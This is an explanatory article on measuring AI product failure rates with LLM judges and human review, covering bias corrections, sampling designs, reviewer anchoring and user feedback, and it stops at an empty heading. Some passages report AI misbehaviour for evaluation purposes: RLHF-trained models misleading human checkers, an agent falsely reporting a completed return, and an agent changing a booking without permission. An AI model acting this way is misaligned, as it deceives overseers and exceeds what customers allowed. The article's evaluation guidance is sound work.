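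A team that uses the correction should therefore report an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives one from this variance, rewritten here for bad responses:

variance = [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − b)² a(1 − a)/m₁ + b² c(1 − c)/m₂] / (c − a)²

Here f is the flag rate, b the bad rate, a the false-alarm rate and c the catch rate. The judge has graded N responses, and people have labelled m₁ good responses and m₂ bad ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for small samples. Grading more responses with the judge shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, the middle term, which comes from false alarms, is by far the largest.

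In the paper's simulation with 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval around the judge's raw score almost never did, because it was narrow and centred on the wrong number.

An interval can be valid but too wide to be useful. If the shop's team labels 500 random responses and applies the correction, it gets 2% ± 2.3 points. If it ignores the judge and just counts the bad responses among the same 500, it gets 2% ± 1.2 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. The same happened in the paper's test on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges with the correction did as well as the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough for the correction to help. The correction works best with an accurate judge and a failure rate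 near 50%, but most products on sale have failure rates far from 50%.

The formula's advantage is that the labelled responses don't need to contain the same share of failures as current traffic. A team can measure the judge's two error rates on an old test set that is half failures and apply them to this week's flag rate, as long as each rate is the same on current traffic as on the test set.

A judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges grade two small models' answers to exam-style questions. On biology, the gap between one judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

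Something similar could happen to the shop. Suppose a new version of its assistant writes chattier replies, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%. The new version still fails 2% of the time, but the judge now flags 7.7% of responses. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 3.2%, so the team wrongly concludes that failures have risen by more than half. Fiedler recommends labelling some responses from each version before assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

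### Having people rate a random part

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates every response and people then rate a random subset. The team wants to estimate the human ratings, and uses the judge's ratings to help fill in the missing ones. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average because the team chooses at random which responses people rate.

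Machine-learning researchers know a closely related method as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. In its simplest form,

estimate = bad rate in the human sample + (flag rate overall − flag rate in the human sample)

Suppose the experts read 500 random responses and find 12 bad ones, or 2.4%. The judge flagged 38 of those 500, or 7.6%, compared with 6.7% of all 10,000. The sample happens to contain a larger share of flagged responses than the full set, so the estimate of bad responses should come down. The formula lowers it by the full 0.9-point difference, to 1.5%.

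That adjustment is too large, because nearly three in four of this judge's flags are false alarms. PPI++, a tuned version, multiplies the adjustment by the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. Here that weight is about 0.27, close to the judge's precision, which makes the estimate 2.2%. A useless judge would get a weight of zero, leaving the human figure unchanged.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They proved that, in large samples, even untuned PPI is more precise than the correction formula, and that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. Their formulas give these margins for the running example:

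| How the team uses 500 random human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±2.3 points |
| PPI, untuned | ±2.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| PPI, tuned | ±1.1 points |

Only the tuned version improves on the people, and not by much.

Kim adds a way to plan the number of human ratings in advance. Let n\* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. With N judge ratings and a share π of them also rated by people,

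σ²/n\* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − R²)]

The left side is the target variance, where σ² is the variance of the human ratings. R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones, so it runs from 0 for a judge that predicts nothing to 1 for a perfect one. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated everything, and the second is the penalty for relying on the judge for the rest. Since people rate n = πN responses, the formula rearranges to

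n = (1 − R²) / (1/n\* − R²/N)

In her example, the team wants the precision that 200 human ratings alone would give, and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge ratings, it needs 0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035), or 65 human ratings. With 400 judge ratings, it needs 93. As the number of judge ratings, N, grows, the requirement falls toward n\*(1 − R²), which is 60, so judge ratings beyond the first couple of thousand add almost nothing, however cheap they are.

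The shop's judge is less useful than the one in that example. It agrees with the expert 94.9% of the time, but its R² is about 0.23 because nearly all the agreement is on good responses that it passes. Using it would reduce the human readings needed for a margin of one point from 750 to about 590, a modest but worthwhile saving of a few days' work.

Kim warns that R² has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the team will read too few responses, so she suggests planning with a deliberately low R². The problem is serious when failures are rare, because a small pilot contains so few bad responses that its estimate of R² could be almost any value. Her method also assumes that the human ratings are correct.

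Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe a method that helps when human labels are scarce. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates less variable, and it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses as one group.

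### A limit on the savings

Better statistics can't improve on this by much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when people label a uniform random sample and verdicts are yes or no, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − R²). For the shop's judge that factor is 1.29, so 500 human labels can be as informative as about 645 at most.

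Under their main theorem, R² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the generator answers correctly. The judge can then at best double the value of the human labels. The running example meets this condition, since the judge is right 94.9% of the time and the generator 98%.

The shop's judge makes 510 mistakes in 10,000 responses, and its generator makes 200. Under a more general version of the theorem, the ceiling would rise to four if the judge made half as many mistakes as the generator, or 100 here. So as the generator improves, it becomes harder for the same judge to save human labels.

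Dorner and colleagues also measured the factor on two benchmarks. It stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models from 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

There are two ways around the limit. One is to give the judge an easier task than the generator's. For example, a judge with the refund policy and the delivery date in its prompt may well make fewer mistakes than an assistant handling a whole conversation. The other is to sample non-uniformly, which can help a great deal when failures are rare.

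### Reading what the judge passed

The simplest alternative to uniform sampling is to read only the responses the judge flagged. This finds failures efficiently, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate or the catch rate, because both depend on how many bad responses the judge passed.

People have to read some of the responses the judge passed, though they will usually find few or no bad ones. If 20 of 9,330 passed responses are bad, a random check of 300 has a 52% chance of finding none of them. The team would have to read about 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

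Finding no bad responses in a sample of passes is informative, but less than people tend to assume. If a share p of the passes is bad, the chance of reading n of them without finding a bad one is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after n clean readings the team can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean readings the limit is 1%, or 93 misses among the 9,330 passes. The judge could then have caught as few as 180 of 273 bad responses, or 66%. Lowering the limit to 0.2%, close to the true figure, takes 1,500 clean readings.

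*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for language models that write code. It reports that when the researchers used their labels on direct sampling, most of the failure types they were studying never appeared.

### Splitting the sample by verdict

In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the responses into groups, draws a random sample from each and weights the results by the size of the group. The judge's verdict is a natural way to divide them. Suppose the experts read 200 random flags and 300 random passes, and find 54 bad responses among the flags and one among the passes:

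- 54 of 200 flags is 27%, and 27% of 670 is about 181.
- 1 of 300 passes is 0.33%, and 0.33% of 9,330 is about 31.

That makes 212 bad responses, or 2.1%. The weights are essential because dividing the 55 bad responses by the 500 readings would give a failure rate of 11%.

This design does reasonably well at both aims. The table shows the average number of bad responses found and the standard error of the estimated failure rate for each way of allocating 500 readings in the running example.

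| 500 readings | Bad responses found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 10 | 0.63 points, or 0.55 with tuned PPI |
| All from judge flags | 134 | No estimate possible |
| 200 flags and 300 passes | 55 | 0.33 points |

A plain random sample would need almost 1,800 readings to match the precision of the last row, more than three times as many. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only uniform sampling. The gain comes from reading flagged responses far more often than passed ones. Reading a flagged response resolves more uncertainty because flagged responses are a mix of good and bad, while nearly all passed responses are good. The exact split matters little, and reading 250 of each would give about the same precision.

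The standard error measures how much the estimate varies across samples, but any one sample can be misleading. In about half of samples, the 300 passes will contain no bad response, and the estimate will be about 1.8%, all of it from the flags. The team should then use the rule of three to report that undetected misses could raise the figure by up to 0.9 percentage points. The catch rate remains much less certain than the failure rate. If the experts find no misses among the 300 passes, the estimated catch rate is 100%, but one miss lowers it to 85% and two lower it to 74%. A team that needs the catch rate has to read many more passes.

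Kim groups responses by how well the judge predicts human ratings, for example by rubric criterion. In her example, the judge rates 500 responses in each of two groups, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To get an estimate as precise as one from 200 human ratings alone, people need to rate 33 responses in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings by her formula. A poor split, with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, would take 195.

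Stratifying saves little in her results. It cut the number of human ratings by up to 12.9% when the judge was very good in one group and nearly useless in the other, but by barely 2% when R² was 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Her formula assumes that human ratings vary equally within each group. Splitting by the judge's verdict saves more because human ratings don't vary equally within flags and passes.

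Grouping responses can also help people find the misses. Suppose 15 of the shop's 20 misses are in 500 conversations about refunds, where the judge keeps misreading the policy. An expert who reads refund conversations would then find one miss in 33, instead of one in about 470 among all the passes. To do this, the team has to suspect refunds already, perhaps because customers have complained or the policy has just changed. Otherwise, it can group similar responses automatically and read some from each group. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* studies ways to choose responses for human labelling, and according to Kim, choosing them by cluster gave better estimates of how well the judge matched people.

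### Using the judge's confidence

A team can also send people the cases where the judge's confidence is lowest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed this idea in *Trust or Escalate* for judges that choose between two answers. Their system starts with a cheap judge and passes a case to a stronger one if the cheap judge's confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a team could then send the case to a person.

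First the system needs a usable measure of confidence. GPT-4's stated confidence was a poor one. On one benchmark, it was higher for a correct verdict than for an incorrect one only 55% of the time. This figure, called AUROC, would be 50% with guessing. The probability that the model assigned to its own verdict did better, at 64%. Jung and colleagues reached 72% by prompting the judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaging the probabilities.

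They then set the threshold with about 500 human labels:

1. Choose a target, such as 85% agreement with people.
2. Start with a very high threshold, so that the system accepts only the judge's most confident verdicts.
3. Count how often those verdicts disagree with the human labels, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for chance.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds 15%.

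On Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, in line with the method's 90% guarantee. The cases it declined were also harder for people, with annotators agreeing with the majority 82% of the time, compared with 90% on the cases it accepted.

The guarantee covers overall agreement, so it is weak when failures are rare. On the shop's traffic, a judge that confidently passed everything would meet a 95% target without declining any cases. For a useful guarantee, the team would need a separate target for the passes and enough labelled misses to check it.

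Newer systems make escalation much cheaper by using *decision models*, which return a verdict and its probability without writing out any reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a decision model called Jev 1.14 escalated 10% of the cases in the LLMBar benchmark to Claude Opus. The combination was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone, and cost 15% as much. On the harder JudgeBench, Jev escalated 60% of cases, and the combination was still two points less accurate than Opus. A much smaller model, Kev-4B, had to escalate 80% of the LLMBar cases to come within a point of Opus.

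How well a judge's confidence predicts its errors depends on the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 for detecting errors in two of its tests. But on prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge tested performed close to chance and was still confident.

Confident mistakes are the main weakness of choosing what people read this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model had made with high confidence, and found that a panel of three LLM judges, taking the middle verdict, gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. The researchers picked these errors for their confidence, so the figure is much higher than it would be for ordinary mistakes. On all 92 errors that a related model made on a medical benchmark, the three judges repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, against the 28% expected if their errors had been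 independent.

The judge would probably be confident and wrong about the headphone return that never went through, since nothing in the reply would lower even a stronger judge's confidence. A team that sends people only low-confidence cases would never read that reply. It is better to also divide the sample by confidence, with people reading more of the low-confidence cases and a random selection of the high-confidence ones. When Shen and colleagues used this method to estimate failure rates, it cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested.

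### Why hand-picked cases can't give a rate

Uneven sampling works only if the team knows how likely it was to pick each response. In the example with 200 flags and 300 passes, each flagged response that an expert reads represents 670/200, or about 3.4, flagged responses, and each passed response represents 9,330/300, or about 31, passed responses. A response that an engineer picked because it looked odd can't be weighted this way. If 30 of 100 hand-picked conversations are bad, the product's failure rate could be 0.5% or 20%. User flags have the same problem, since nobody knows how likely a customer was to complain.

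Hand-picked failures can also mislead a team about the judge's accuracy. Engineers tend to collect failures that are easy to notice, and a judge probably finds those easier too. A judge that catches 95% of the failures in such a collection may catch a much smaller share of those in live traffic. The correction formula doesn't protect against this, because it assumes the judge makes mistakes equally often on the collection and on live traffic.

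These cases are still useful because they show the team what to fix and make good tests for the next version of the product. But the team should store them separately from the randomly chosen responses and record how each response was chosen. Otherwise, someone could later average the two groups together and get a misleading estimate of the product's overall quality.

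## How can reviewers avoid simply agreeing with the judge?

Every method for choosing and weighting responses relies on reviewers to reach the right verdicts without copying the judge. Many review tools make this harder by showing the judge's verdict beside the response and asking the reviewer to confirm or change it. People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, even if they would have chosen differently on their own, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A reviewer who approves whatever the judge decided is *rubber-stamping*.

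### Seeing a faulty verdict first

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to assess three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing to guilt or all pointing to innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. About half the participants saw this rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own rating of high, medium or low. The others gave their own rating before they saw the AI system's.

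In the third case, 66.2% of the people who answered first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's faulty rating. But only 15 of the 76 people who saw the rating first accepted it. Another 26 changed it to the right answer, and the other 35 changed it only to "medium".

When the participants who answered first saw the faulty rating, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who answered first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen the AI's rating. Answering first again did not improve the final decisions.

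In a spot check, the team should compare the judge's verdict with the reviewer's first verdict. The tool can show the judge's reasoning after the reviewer gives that verdict, but it should store any second verdict separately.

### Anchoring on a language model

The AI in those experiments was fictitious, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used real suggestions from GPT-4. Crowd workers tagged 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the groups chose 40% of the tags it had suggested. When the suggestions were on the screen, they chose 81% to 87%.

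GPT-4's F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when measured against these labels, although its tags were the same. The workers felt more confident but were no faster. Some of them may have been right to follow GPT-4, because many of the tags were a matter of interpretation. But a team that used these labels to evaluate GPT-4 would have been partly comparing it with itself.

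Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this if they all see the same suggestion. When the tool highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, all five people agreed on 38% of them, up from 8% without help. Teams usually take close agreement among reviewers as a sign of good labels, so anchoring can make poor labels look reliable.

A modest amount of anchoring would distort the running example too. Suppose an expert reads all 10,000 responses with the judge's verdicts visible, and accepts a fifth of the judge's mistakes:

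| | True value | Value from the anchored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Precision | 27% | 41% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The judge looks better on every measure and the product looks worse, because most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms.

Reviewers may be especially ready to accept false alarms. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with its five answers marked right or wrong and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was three points too low for some teachers and three points too high for others. When it was too low, the teachers' own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 if it supposedly came from an AI. The researchers'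 regression estimated that the AI label increased the error by 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, its source made no significant difference. A grade that is too harsh resembles a false alarm, although a pass/fail verdict leaves less room for compromise than a ten-point scale.

The review form can also encourage agreement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one ended up rejecting fewer figures than those who did not. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Still, agreeing with the judge is easier when only disagreement requires a written reason, so it is better to ask for a reason with every verdict.

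Paying a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference in this experiment, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Participants who distrusted AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures, so a team that chose only sceptics as reviewers would get more false alarms.

### When corrections repeat the judge's mistakes

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay by the computer scientist Laura Dietz, argues that anchored reviews also damage the judge. Many teams use reviewers' corrections as examples in the judge's prompt. Suppose the shop's judge passes a reply that accepts a return after six weeks, and a reviewer who sees "PASS" agrees. The team then adds the reply to the prompt as a good example. The judge passes more replies like it, reviewers confirm those too, and measured agreement rises while more bad replies get through.

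Dietz gives no measurements of this loop. Schroeder and colleagues' results support the first step well, and the rest is plausible because teams add examples to a prompt to change the judge's verdicts. How far the error spreads would depend on how many examples the team uses and how many are wrong.

The essay also overstates the criminal-case experiments when it cites them as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a system that shows its answer first. In the study by Agudo and colleagues, only 25 of the 150 participants went along with the faulty rating, and many of the others hedged by choosing "medium". A pass/fail form has no such option, so it is hard to say how many of those who hedged would have sided with the judge.

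### Reviewers working without help

If the tool hides the judge's verdict, the reviewer has to compare a long answer with a complicated rubric without help. People miss details, get tired and interpret the rubric differently. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of language models and misinformation, two people independently graded 60 replies for harm on a three-point scale and agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.54. Only two of their 18 disagreements crossed the threshold that mattered for the study's main result, so a pass/fail question at that threshold would have avoided most of them.

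Reviewers also change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used a tool for building automatic graders. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

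For example, a reviewer at the shop might pass the first 20 replies that tell customers to print a return label. Then a customer writes that he has no printer, and the reviewer decides that replies should also mention the QR code that the post office accepts. The new rule is better, but the reviewer judged the first 20 replies by the old one. If the team compares all the reviewer's verdicts with the judge's, some of the disagreements will come from the change of rule.

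Nine people are too few to show how common criteria drift is, but reviewers can guard against it with little effort. They can grade a small batch, agree on the rubric, and then regrade that batch before they start on the sample that counts. Later changes to the rubric take more work, since somebody has to reread every earlier response that the new rule might affect.

Training can also make a generator's mistakes harder to see. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which people accepted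 wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

Those models are now old, and the reviewers were short of time. But answers have since become longer and more technical, and those in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study were too hard for people to compare. A reviewer who can't independently check a fluent, confident answer may therefore agree with the judge for the same bad reason, that the answer reads well.

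### What the remedies cost

Hiding the judge's verdict removes one source of error, and other remedies deal with the reviewers' own mistakes:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading before seeing the verdict | A change to the review tool | Anchoring | Reviewers' own mistakes |
| Two reviewers, with a third for disputes | Slightly more than twice the reading | Slips and individual misreadings | Mistakes that reviewers share |
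| Planted failures | Preparing and reading extra examples | Measuring what reviewers miss | Failures unlike the planted ones |
| Domain experts | Higher pay and fewer available people | Errors that take knowledge to notice | Anchoring |
| Lists of required facts | Writing a list for each question | Vague criteria and repeated reading | Errors outside the list |

Double review matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer gets 5% of verdicts wrong, on good and bad responses alike. In the running example, they would correctly fail 190 of the 200 bad responses and wrongly fail 490 of the 9,800 good ones. The estimated failure rate would be 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If two such reviewers judged every response and a third settled disagreements, about 0.7% of the final verdicts would be wrong and the estimate would be 2.7%. The third reviewer would have to read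 about one response in ten.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, so they have to work separately, without seeing one another's answers.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that work with people, using a GPT-4.1 judge to score parts of each run. To check the judge, the researchers plan to have people review a sample of 600 items, including 120 statements about whether a task succeeded and 120 individual agent actions. Two people will grade each item using the judge's rubric, and a third will settle disagreements. This makes 1,200 initial labels, or about 300 for each of the four reviewers.

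In a separate check of 79 of the benchmark's test scenarios, three people from a pool of four rated each scenario on ten criteria. All three gave the same rating 78% of the time, and at least two agreed 97% of the time. The average scenario scored 18.1 out of 20, so much of this agreement would have arisen by chance.

The choice of cases for the third reviewer can reintroduce the judge's influence. If a team reopens only the verdicts that differ from the judge's, agreement with the judge can only rise or stay the same, and responses that the reviewer and the judge both got wrong are never rechecked. *Beyond Belief* gave its third reviewer ten replies on which one person's grade differed from an automated grade, mixed with ten on which both people already agreed, without revealing which were which. The agreed cases served as a check on whether the third reviewer was applying the same standard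 as the others.

A team can use planted failures in the same way to estimate the reviewers' own catch rate. If a reviewer finds 17 of 20 planted failures, the estimate is 85%, but the 95% interval is about 62% to 97%. The team must exclude these items when calculating the product's failure rate.

The planted failures also need to vary in difficulty. In the greenhouse gas experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A team that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. The 31% figure is also a good reason to use experts, or at least to train reviewers in the rules. Expertise does not remove anchoring, however. The Greek teachers were professionals with the marked answers in front of them, and they still left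 much of the harsh error uncorrected.

### Listing the facts instead of grading the answer

Dietz's preferred solution is to give people a different job. In *nugget-based* grading, an expert lists the facts that a good answer must contain, and a model checks each answer for them. Researchers have used forms of this method for over two decades, and language models make the matching much cheaper. For a customer who asks about returning headphones after six weeks, the shop's list might be:

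- The return period is 30 days from delivery.
- These headphones are outside that period.
- A manufacturer's warranty may still cover a fault.

The expert writes the list before reading any reply, so the judge's verdict can't influence it. The same list works for every later version of the assistant. It is most useful for a fixed set of test questions or questions that many customers ask. Writing a list for an unusual conversation may take longer than grading the reply.

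A reply can also state all three facts and still promise a refund, so the list needs to include forbidden statements. The list won't help reviewers detect a failure that doesn't show in the text, such as the return that the software never created. Criteria drift can also still happen, because experts may think of some facts only after seeing replies that omit them.

The model that does the matching is still an LLM judge, although each of its decisions is narrower. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models judge whether research reports and code meet individual rubric items, and found that they still made many errors. Checking several items at once saved effort but made the models less accurate. A majority vote over several verdicts helped, though each extra vote helped less.

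People should therefore spot-check the matching as well. This is quicker than grading a whole reply if the model identifies the sentence it relied on, but reviewers still have to read everything to confirm that a fact is missing. Dietz is also working on tools that mark likely matches in advance. These could save a lot of reading, but they could also anchor reviewers on a smaller scale, so they are worth comparing with unaided matching.

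### Can AI help the reviewer?

The main reason to show reviewers the judge's verdict is that it is usually right. In the two cases where the AI was right in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw its rating first answered both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who answered before seeing it. The benefit did not recur in the larger second experiment. The shop's judge is right 94.9% of the time, so a reviewer who follows it will usually be right too, but the purpose of a spot check is to find the 5.1% of verdicts that are wrong.

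The judge's help can be useful after the reviewer has given a verdict. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate, saw an algorithm's and then gave a final answer were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who had no help. The comparison doesn't show whether they did better than the algorithm alone.

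A model's labels can also capture things that people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what short texts revealed about the speaker, and saw the model's labels only after choosing their own. The model correctly labelled the speaker of the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. An expert then reviewed cases chosen mainly because the human and model labels differed.

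If a reviewer misses 15% of bad responses and the judge misses 10%, only 1.5% will get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But a subtle error is probably hard for both to catch, so the combined miss rate will be higher. Their false alarms also add up, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person should make the final decision.

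Evidence from more demanding work is less encouraging. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science results could be reproduced. They found that teams assisted by general-purpose language models had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and found fewer major errors. The assisted teams did do better than AI working autonomously, which reproduced 37% of results. Newer models may do better, but a team shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch more errors because they have an AI assistant. It can test this by giving the assistant to half the reviewers and giving everyone the same planted failures to find.

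### Reviewing a long agent run

An agent may take dozens of steps before it writes its final message, and a reviewer who reads only that message sees only the agent's own account of what happened. For example, the message may say "I've started your return" when the log shows that the request to create the return failed. The message can also anchor the reviewer's judgment, much as a judge's verdict can. It makes sense for the reviewer to look up the return in the order system first, then read the log, and read the message last.

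Research agents give reviewers even more to check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by such agents, notes that an auditor has to read a long report, inspect a large file system and decide whether particular statements are supported. A number may be in the files but come from a different experiment, and the sentence that reports it will still read well.

The reviewer also has to decide whether to grade the outcome or the steps. In one task from Wu and colleagues, an airline customer wants the cheapest economy flights for the following day. Working alone, the agent keeps the business-class cabin and changes the booking without permission. Either mistake would be a failure, and an agent could choose the right seats and still change the booking without permission. Under one of the benchmark's safety measures, a run therefore fails if the agent takes any unsafe action,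 even if the agent later repairs the damage. When an action requires the customer's approval, software can check the log for that approval, so neither a judge nor a reviewer has to.

When a judge grades every step, small error rates add up quickly. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and those errors are unrelated, about 40% of safe 50-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. A judge that looks accurate on single steps can therefore be nearly useless for deciding which runs to reject. The audit plan for *HAS-BENCH* samples similar numbers of safe and unsafe individual actions. This is a sensible way to measure the judge's errors, but the team would also need to check some complete runs.

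Nobody can read every step of every sampled run, so a reviewer can start with the steps that changed something outside the conversation, such as payments, bookings and file deletions, and work backwards to see what the agent knew at the time. Reading a few other steps at random helps catch problems the team didn't expect, for example a search that sent a customer's address to another company.

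## What do user flags reveal, and what do they leave out?

Even a reviewer who reads the whole log sees only what the system recorded. Users know what they wanted, and they find out what happens after the conversation ends. If a shop's log shows a return request that the courier's system never received, only the customer will notice that no return label came.

Flags can also expose failures that nobody thought to put in the rubric. The assistant might send correct return instructions as an image, which a blind customer's screen reader can't read. A judge with a rubric about refunds would pass the reply, and so would most reviewers, but a single complaint could alert the team.

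### How users give feedback

A thumbs-down takes one click and marks a response as bad without explaining why. A complaint form can supply the reason, but many people leave it blank. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers software that comments on English learners' essays. Students disliked 45 comments and gave a reason for 22. They called 20 of those 22 comments wrong, and the other two reasons concerned the text that the software had highlighted.

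Many users complain to the chatbot itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such remarks into five kinds. They took 300 conversations from a public collection, removed those that were offensive or not in English, and labelled the remaining 223 by hand. About a third of these contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

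| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "How do I return the headphones?", asked again in other words | 37 |
| Asking for something the answer left out | "Which address do I send them to?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, they arrived last week, not last month." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
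| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

A correction is more useful than "that's wrong" because the team learns what to fix. Repeated requests are the most common kind of feedback and probably the easiest to miss, since each message looks normal on its own. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the same conversations, it found 58 of the 101 cases and produced 76 false alarms. A current model should do better, but some cases are hard for people too. Agreement between two annotators on which messages contained feedback was only 0.65 (kappa).

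The measured rate of feedback also depends on how feedback is defined. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although the user may have thought of labels only after seeing the plot. With this broad definition, it found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and classified about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative.

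Some teams use behaviour instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists signals such as whether someone continues the conversation or comes back the next day. These signals are plentiful but ambiguous. A person may continue a conversation because it is useful or because the first answer failed. The developers of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, used clicks on links as their measure of success. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), the click rate averaged 5.5% on reports that an LLM judge rated highly and 3.8% on those it rated poorly. Clicks were therefore somewhat related to the judge's ratings of quality, but they were weak evidence about any one report.

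### How often users leave feedback

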